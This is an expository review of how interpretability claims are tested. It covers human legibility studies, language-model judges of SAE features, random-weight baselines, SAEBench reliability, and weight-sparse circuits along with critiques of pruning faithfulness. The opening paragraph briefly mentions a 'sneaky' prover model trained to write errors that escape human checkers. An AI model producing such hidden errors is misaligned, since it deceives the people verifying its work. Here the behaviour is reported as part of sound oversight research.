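This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings in several ways. The task has right answers, the judges had not designed the method, and the comparison model shows what happens without the checkability reward. But the incorrect solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's unintended mistakes. An auditor may also face errors written to escape notice, which the team tested only in a pilot. In that pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge.

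A solution that is easy to check may reveal little about the model. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as the reader's ability to verify the solution, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy that comes from training for legibility by letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to rewrite the solution for people. The rewritten solution could be mathematically sound without accurately describing how the first model found the answer.

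### Who takes part and what they see

Barbiero accepts the usual argument for human studies, that only people can show what people understand, for some claims but not all. A claim that people can predict a model's behavior or intervene on it needs a user study, but researchers can check a formal property, such as whether the model obeys a stated constraint, by analysis or measurement. When a claim needs participants, the experiments on ratings suggest that measuring what they can do is better than asking for their opinion.

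The result depends on which examples the participants see. Elhage and colleagues chose neurons at random, which prevented them from showing only the most interpretable ones, but for each neuron they showed the text that activated it most strongly. They also did not deliberately include text that fitted the apparent rule but left the neuron inactive. A neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could therefore have passed as a music neuron. Sampling examples from the full range of activations, including zero, would address both problems.

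Expertise can shift results in either direction. The SoLU raters had long experience with neurons and may have recognised patterns that an outside auditor would miss. Details that a specialist would find useful may overwhelm members of the public. A study should therefore recruit people like those who will use the method, or at least test whether experts and newcomers rank the models in the same order.

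Time limits matter for similar reasons. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave contractors too little time to read everything, so they measured how quickly errors become apparent. Someone with an hour might check both models' solutions equally well. The SoLU raters spent at most two minutes on a neuron, while Elhage and colleagues point out that an earlier group devoted two papers to a handful of curve-detecting neurons. A safety audit might last weeks, and a method that saves time on a first look may make no difference to what auditors eventually find.

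Sample size includes the number of responses and training runs as well as the number of participants. Hase and Bansal had about 180 to 320 responses for each method and type of data, with margins of error of roughly ten points. Cutting those margins to about three points would take around ten times as many responses. The nearly 16,000 judgements in the prover-verifier study give much more precise averages, but the helpful prover's solutions all came from one series of training rounds, so more judgements would not show whether a second series would turn out the same way. The SoLU study had only three raters, but it repeated the comparison at five model sizes, which is better evidence that the training change made the difference.

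Cost limits studies with human participants. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards. They published their participants' responses so that other researchers could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgements.

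## Automated judges and random baselines

Many researchers use language models as raters because rating by hand takes too long. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At two minutes per neuron, the most that the SoLU raters allowed themselves, one person would need more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce millions of features for a single model.

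### How a language model scores a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual procedure:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record how strongly a neuron or feature activates on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show a language model some of the passages with their activations, and ask it for a short description of what sets the feature off.
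3. Give the description and some other passages to a judge, which is another language model or a fresh copy of the same one. The judge predicts the activations without seeing them.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The correlation between the two is the score.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. The vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but most of the neurons they described were not very interesting.

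Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. Researchers usually did it only on passages that activate the feature, so a description that was far too broad could still score well. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tasks that need less compute and include passages where the feature is inactive. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well the descriptions of 81 features fitted particular passages.

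| Score | What the judge does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Picks out the passages in which the activating tokens are correctly marked | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs assume that Llama 3.1 70B is the judge. Fuzzing scores correlate best with human ratings, but at a correlation of 0.69 the two can still disagree about many individual features. Like other human ratings, these measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons more directly. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that the neurons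 carried the concepts described.

The score also depends on choices unrelated to the network under study. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations became much less accurate for weaker ones, which a test on the strongest activations would have missed. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) objects that the results vary with the model that writes the descriptions, its prompt and the dataset, and that the procedure uses one black box to explain another. It proposes reading some features directly from the weights, which works best for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

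### Scores for networks with random weights

If automated scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

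- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model in which random numbers replace all the trained weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals in each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random embedding every time it occurs.

Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The measure was the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, results for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the noise control was close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the randomised networks about as well as those of the trained network.

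In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The overlap in larger models does not seem to come from poorly trained SAEs, because Heap and colleagues saw similar patterns when they repeated some of the experiments with ten times as much training data and with SAEs of other sizes.

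The features differed in kind. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one feature activated on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or a vehicle's documents. Another activated on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such features are easy to describe, but they respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning.

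Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens,

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on four different tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised networks it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

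Entropy cannot replace the interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But when Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures together for the largest model, the trained network had features that scored high on both. Each of these features responded to many different tokens, yet a single description still covered those tokens. In the randomised networks, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

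### Why random weights can score well

Text has a sparse structure of its own, since any given word is absent from most passages. A random network can pass this structure on without having learned anything about it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of mostly zero values, one for each property of the text, and the columns of D are the directions for those properties. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

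Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same. An SAE trained on the output can therefore recover features that correspond to properties of the text, just as one trained on the input can.

Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks with a nonlinear step. SAEs could also represent the outputs sparsely, in some cases more sparsely than the inputs. Random networks may therefore both preserve and add to the apparent structure, and the experiments do not show which effect matters more in transformers. The noise control supports the general explanation, because its scores fell almost to chance when each word's embedding changed every time it appeared, even though all the other weights were trained.

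The judge's task makes these features look good. To score well on the "papers" feature, a judge only has to look for the word "papers", which few randomly chosen passages contain. Counterexamples that use the same word with another meaning would make the task harder. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In Heap and colleagues' experiment the language model was random and the SAE was trained. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping a trained language model and fixing parts of the SAE at random values. For an activation vector x, the SAE's sparse list z and its reconstruction x̂ are

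z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine when each feature activates. The decoder weights W_dec hold the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. The three baselines restrict one or the other:

- **Frozen Decoder** gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder** also starts from random directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
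- **Frozen Encoder** fixes the encoder weights at random values, so that training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and SAEs with 73,728 features. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE, then judged whether each of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the feature most closely associated with a concept, such as a profession or a positive review, and trained a probe on it. For causal editing, they copied feature values from one word to another. For example, an edit might make the model answer that Paris is in Japan, but it should not change the model's answer that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts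 unchanged.

The paper's headline comparison is between the random baselines and fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three, as the results for one common SAE design show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
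| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two decoder baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature activates, and both baselines learn this freely. The Frozen Encoder's activation patterns stay random. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and the trained SAE did clearly better.

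The Soft-Frozen Decoder also leaves considerable room for learning. A direction can become 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely fixed directions, it was 0.55 or 0.56.

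Across three layers and two language models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the scores are equal, because each SAE had only three seeds. An edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail completely at the intended change but leave all other facts alone. At two of the three layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Those editing results are uninformative, because a baseline could come close to them by doing almost nothing.

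The experiment does establish that a respectable probing score is weak evidence about any single feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, and even the Frozen Encoder scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

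### An audit of the benchmark

Researchers usually compare SAEs on a standard set of tests called SAEBench, which includes automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first scored one SAE five times with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary for the same SAE. He then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level, which is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the repeated scores.

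| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |

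Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the features linked to one class, such as a profession, makes only the probe for that class get worse. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, makes a biased probe less biased. Both metrics have serious problems beyond noise. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAEs received more training. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

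Automated interpretability gave repeatable scores, and by Chanin's threshold the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than the noise from rescoring, though the comparison is rough because his SAE and judge were different. But a repeatable score may measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check sparse probing against known artificial features, and it generally tracked SAE quality. He could not check automated interpretability this way, because those features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

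The scores were also poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures varied clearly more between variants than between seeds and training checkpoints, and automated interpretability was not one of them. If a team trained one SAE of each variant and chose the one with the highest score, the choice would mostly depend on the random seeds.

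### Measures that separate trained from random

Neither group that built random baselines concludes that trained SAEs are useless. Heap and colleagues say SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, but the average score doesn't show it. Two sets of features can be equally easy to describe even when one responds to single words and the other to ideas. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

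Some comparisons favour learned features. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early use of the automated score, reports that learned features scored higher than random directions and single neurons. The random directions did not score noticeably better when they were given an activation threshold so that, like the learned features, they ignored weak matches.

Paulo and colleagues devised a score based on what a feature does to the output. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that a judge assigns to the feature's description. Strong interventions can make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat itself, so they compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random SAE, and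 real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. The score also identified some features that the usual method missed, such as one that made the model write about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple pattern.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) replaced the language-model judge with existing human labels for images. They trained SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. To compute a matching score for each labelled concept, such as a striped belly on a bird, they looked for up to three features that together activate on the images with that label. Larger SAEs are more likely to match a concept by chance, so when comparing SAEs of different sizes, the researchers subtracted from each score that of an untrained SAE of the same size.

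They then tested the matches on pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid belly and a striped one. From the solid belly to the striped one, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If "striped" switches on in 60% of pairs and "solid" switches off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. On CLIP, this score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score was also clearly lower. Three older measures did not consistently separate the conditions, and one of them was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

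This is good evidence that a score can pass a random-baseline test. The test was easier than those above, because the untrained SAE had random weights throughout, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' baselines were partly trained. The image models were fully trained, so the experiment does not show whether the scores would distinguish a trained network from a random one. The method also needs labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not have.

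### What to report for a training method

A team that claims a training method makes features easier to interpret should report interpretability scores for both the trained baseline model and an untrained network with the same architecture as the new model. The untrained network serves as a control, like the random labels used to measure a probe's selectivity. This control matters most when the method changes the architecture, because the new design may raise the score before training begins. For example, OpenAI reported that models trained with different activation functions got higher explanation scores. An activation function that sets most units to zero will also do so in a network with random weights, and that alone might make the remaining activity easier to describe.

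Suppose a new design scores 0.85 after training and an ordinary one scores 0.80. If the untrained versions score 0.84 and 0.70, training added only 0.01 to the new design and 0.10 to the ordinary one. The new design may still be easier to interpret, but the team could not claim that the design had learned more interpretable features. If the method changes only the loss, both models can start from the same untrained network. Subtracting that network's score then cannot change their ranking, but it still shows how much of each model's score was present before training.

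How researchers randomise the network also affects the result. Heap and colleagues found that networks with re-randomised weights resembled the trained networks more closely than networks at initialisation did, possibly because re-randomising kept the overall size of the trained weights. A team should test both kinds of random network. If the training method forces most weights to zero, the team should randomise only the nonzero weights, because otherwise the random network would lose the property being tested.

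The team should use the same judge, prompts and text for every network. If the method relies on SAEs, they should also train new ones for each network from several seeds. They should report how many different tokens the features respond to, or include counterexamples that use the same words in other senses. Otherwise, a network full of features that respond to a word like "papers" whatever it means could get the same score as one whose features distinguish "papers" meaning essays from "papers" meaning sheets of sandpaper.

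## Small circuits and sparse weights

Even if a neuron responds to one clear idea, describing that idea does not explain how the rest of the model uses it. Researchers who study circuits therefore also examine the connections, and they treat a smaller circuit as a sign that the model is easier to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of evidence in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025).

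### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

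In a dense transformer, a neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. A neuron with only a few connections cannot read a concept that is spread over hundreds of channels, so training favours models that keep each concept in a few places. The team made the models wider to compensate for the lost connections. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits. Making the weights sparser at a fixed width also gave smaller circuits but raised the loss. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

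### Cutting a model down to one task

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers pruned the model to a circuit. Their nodes are very small units: single neurons, single attention channels, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to minimise

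task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of a node. Nodes that are switched off stay at their average activation over the training text (mean ablation). The procedure then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15).

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Because the losses matched, the sparse model's circuits were not smaller just because it was less capable.

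The team then did the opposite, ablating only the nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and the model did much worse on the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) accordingly describes the connections in its example circuit as both sufficient and necessary. In the paper, Gao and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which would require the circuit to keep working when the other nodes take values from random pieces of training text. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve than good performance with every other node fixed at its average value.

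### Closing a string

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron activates for either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, which determines how much attention a token attracts, and the second as its value, which is the information the head copies.
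3. The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends mainly to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
4. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

The share of attention that token t receives is exp(q·kₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ). If q·k is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for the other 19 tokens, the opening mark gets 148/(148 + 19), or 89% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.89 or −0.89, which is enough to tell the two marks apart.

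Gao and colleagues read three circuits by hand in this way, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these three circuits don't show what a reader would find in the other 17.

| Task | Mechanism | Edges attached to the components described | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Find the opening mark and copy its type | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | "Confident" |
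| Close a flat or nested list | Average the opening brackets, then apply a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 on components left out of the description | "Reasonably confident" |
| Recall a variable's type | Copy the variable's name to its type, then look up the type by name | 100 | A belief based on inspecting the circuit |

The third column shows how much a circuit diagram can leave out. A component in the diagram may have many other connections that matter for other tasks. For the string circuit, the researchers think someone could trace the mechanism without knowing the task in advance, as an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour would have to do. They doubt this is possible for the other two circuits.

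### A failure predicted from a circuit

The list task asks whether the next token should be one closing bracket or two. The model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. With b opening brackets in n tokens, the signal for nesting depth is proportional to

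b / n

Dividing the number of opening brackets by the number of tokens is a poor way to count brackets, because the result falls as tokens are added between them. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the result is above 0.07. At 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, the result drops to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat list.

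Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model and found that it failed on long nested lists. The errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal. The mechanism also implies that unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text should make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one. When the researchers put such brackets in a code comment, the model wrongly predicted two closing brackets.

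The averaging mechanism predicts which wrong answer the model will give and how the error depends on length, and it also explains the opposite error. Someone might have guessed that the model would struggle with long lists, since many small models do, but a general difficulty with long inputs would not account for all of this.

Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too. This suggests that findings from a sparse model can apply to dense ones, though the models could make the same mistake through different mechanisms. To link the two more directly, the team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the change to the dense model through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe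 these results as preliminary.

### What pruning can invent

Drori (2026) posted the first detailed challenge, a replication titled *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, on the web forum LessWrong. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. On two of the tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The main result therefore mostly held on different text and tasks, although the models differed in their number of nonzero weights.

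Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models were doing. One task was to continue a sentence such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have built that behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

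Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another case, an attention head attended to the character's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names. Someone studying the pruned model would have learned about a mechanism that the full model did not use.

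The most serious failure occurred on new inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two characters always had different genders. Two rules give the right pronoun in such sentences: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second. The rules give different pronouns when both characters have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have mostly relied on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

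Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Before each layer, a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. Suppose the full model's activations have length 10, with a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. Rescaling to length 1 reduces that component to 0.2. If pruning leaves activations of length 1 with a component of 0.5 in that direction, rescaling doesn't change it. The circuit therefore gives a stronger answer than the full model, although it contains only a quarter of the original signal. When Drori held the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale does not solve the whole problem.

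Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, while adding about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post, however, had generally got smaller circuits from averages. Because the two methods differ, the experiments do not establish how often the original circuits have these faults. Drori blames the pruning procedure and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

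Gao and colleagues argued that unnatural activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. This is plausible for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for one that performs well, so it can find the rare ones that help.

Another commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which researchers ablate random or deliberately chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. Suppose two of these nodes contribute +4 and −4 to the score for the right answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the usual test does not detect them. Removing only the first lowers the score by 4, which shows that the model depends on it. In the adversarial version, an optimiser searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage. It must use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, because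 otherwise it could exploit noise in single examples and break even a faithful circuit.

Other tools for finding circuits can have similar faults. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a small logical model with a known mechanism. It found that cross-layer transcoders, which are widely used, could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The replacement gave the right outputs but misdescribed how the model reached them.

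### Counting edges or nodes

The sixteenfold difference is in the number of edges, a measure that favours sparse models. If four neurons read from five channels in a dense layer, the circuit has 20 edges, because every neuron connects to every channel. In a sparse layer, the same nine nodes might have only six edges. Six edges are easier to trace than 20, but the task still involves nine components.

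*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the choice between counting weights and counting nodes can matter. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced the model's decisions, whether or not they were correct. Zhang limited the effect of normalisation in the search and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. The sparse models' circuits contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, respectively, but a slightly larger share of the model's nodes, at 15.6–15.9% compared with 15.0%.

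Removing weights from a finished model therefore did not simplify its decisions. This does not contradict the results from sparse training, because a model that is sparse from early in training can learn a different computation. Drori counted nodes and still found mostly smaller circuits in the sparse models. Zhang suggests training the same image classifier with sparse weights from scratch, which would separate the effect of sparse training from the effect of having fewer weights to count.

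Other researchers have made activations sparse instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Removing those 11 left 20% of the probability, so other neurons could partly replace them. Across 15 more examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a task with many different inputs.

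Small circuits also exist in ordinary models, if researchers use suitable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that in dense language models, circuits built from individual neurons are about as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense model's weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections, which researchers can keep or remove. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits built from these units had fewer edges than circuits from competing methods for dense models, at the same level of performance.

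The sixteenfold figure comes from pruning individual neurons and channels, so it does not compare the sparse model with the best available account of the dense model.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

Circuit studies start from a chosen task, so they can miss what the same components do on other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask when each weight matters across the whole range of training text. They remove a weight, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

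They then remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight and L_rule the loss with the weight restored only in those places, the rule's score for recovery is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, recovery is 80%. A good rule must recover at least 75%. Restoring the weight only where the rule does *not* apply must recover at most 25%, and the rule may cover no more than half of the text.

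| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The stricter test cut the rates much more for dense models than for sparse ones, so the sparse models' advantage does not come from rules that happened to fit one sample. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking.

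Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the strict test. Some may have a clear function that a short rule about nearby words cannot express. For instance, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could refer only to the current word and +0.83 when it could also refer to the previous eight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their results support the claim that sparse training gives weights more distinct roles but don't confirm the mechanism in any circuit diagram.

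### When analysts make different choices

Two competent researchers may also find different circuits in the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens with GPT-2 small, a dense model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to ablate nodes, how to score a circuit and which prompts to use, and took every option from published software.

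Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. If n_c combinations lead to statement c, out of N in total, the chance that two of them disagree is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

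Of all pairs of combinations of the seven choices, 73.2% led to different statements about the circuit. The most common statement, reached with 41% of the combinations, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, reached with 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The scoring method was the most influential choice, but even with it fixed, 59.4% of pairs still led to different statements.

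Much of this disagreement was about size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a statement about the 10 most important edges can differ from one about the top 10,000 without contradicting it. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs differed on where in the model the behaviour was located, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore contained information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

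Mahale studied one dense model and one task, so the 73% figure is not an estimate for sparse models. Researchers could use the same design to test a training method by running the full set of choices on a sparse model and its dense baseline. If analysts agreed more often about the sparse model at equal circuit sizes, that would be evidence that the training had made its mechanisms easier to identify. It would be better evidence than a difference in circuit size found with one set of choices.

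### Size and prediction

A small circuit shows that a few components can perform a task while the rest of the model stays fixed at chosen values. If sparse models repeatedly have smaller circuits than matched baselines under the same procedure, sparse training has made tasks easier to isolate with that procedure. Smaller circuits also take less time to read. But pruning selects for small size and correct answers, so a circuit with both properties shows only that the search succeeded. Drori's nonsense circuit was also small and gave correct answers.

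A prediction about new inputs is a harder test because the search did not use those inputs. The list circuit is especially persuasive because pruning selected it for giving right answers on ordinary lists, but the researchers used it to predict when the full model would give wrong ones. If the circuit had been an artefact of pruning, there would have been little reason to expect the full model to make those particular mistakes. The same kind of test exposed Drori's faulty circuits, which made wrong predictions about the full model when both characters had the same gender.

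Zhang tested a prediction on a larger scale. If a class's circuit contains what the model needs to recognise that class, restoring the circuit's pruned weights should repair most of the damage. Doing so repaired 93% of the damage across the 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random parts of the model repaired at most 42%. These controls show how much a poor circuit would have repaired, whereas a single successful prediction might be luck or the best of several attempts.

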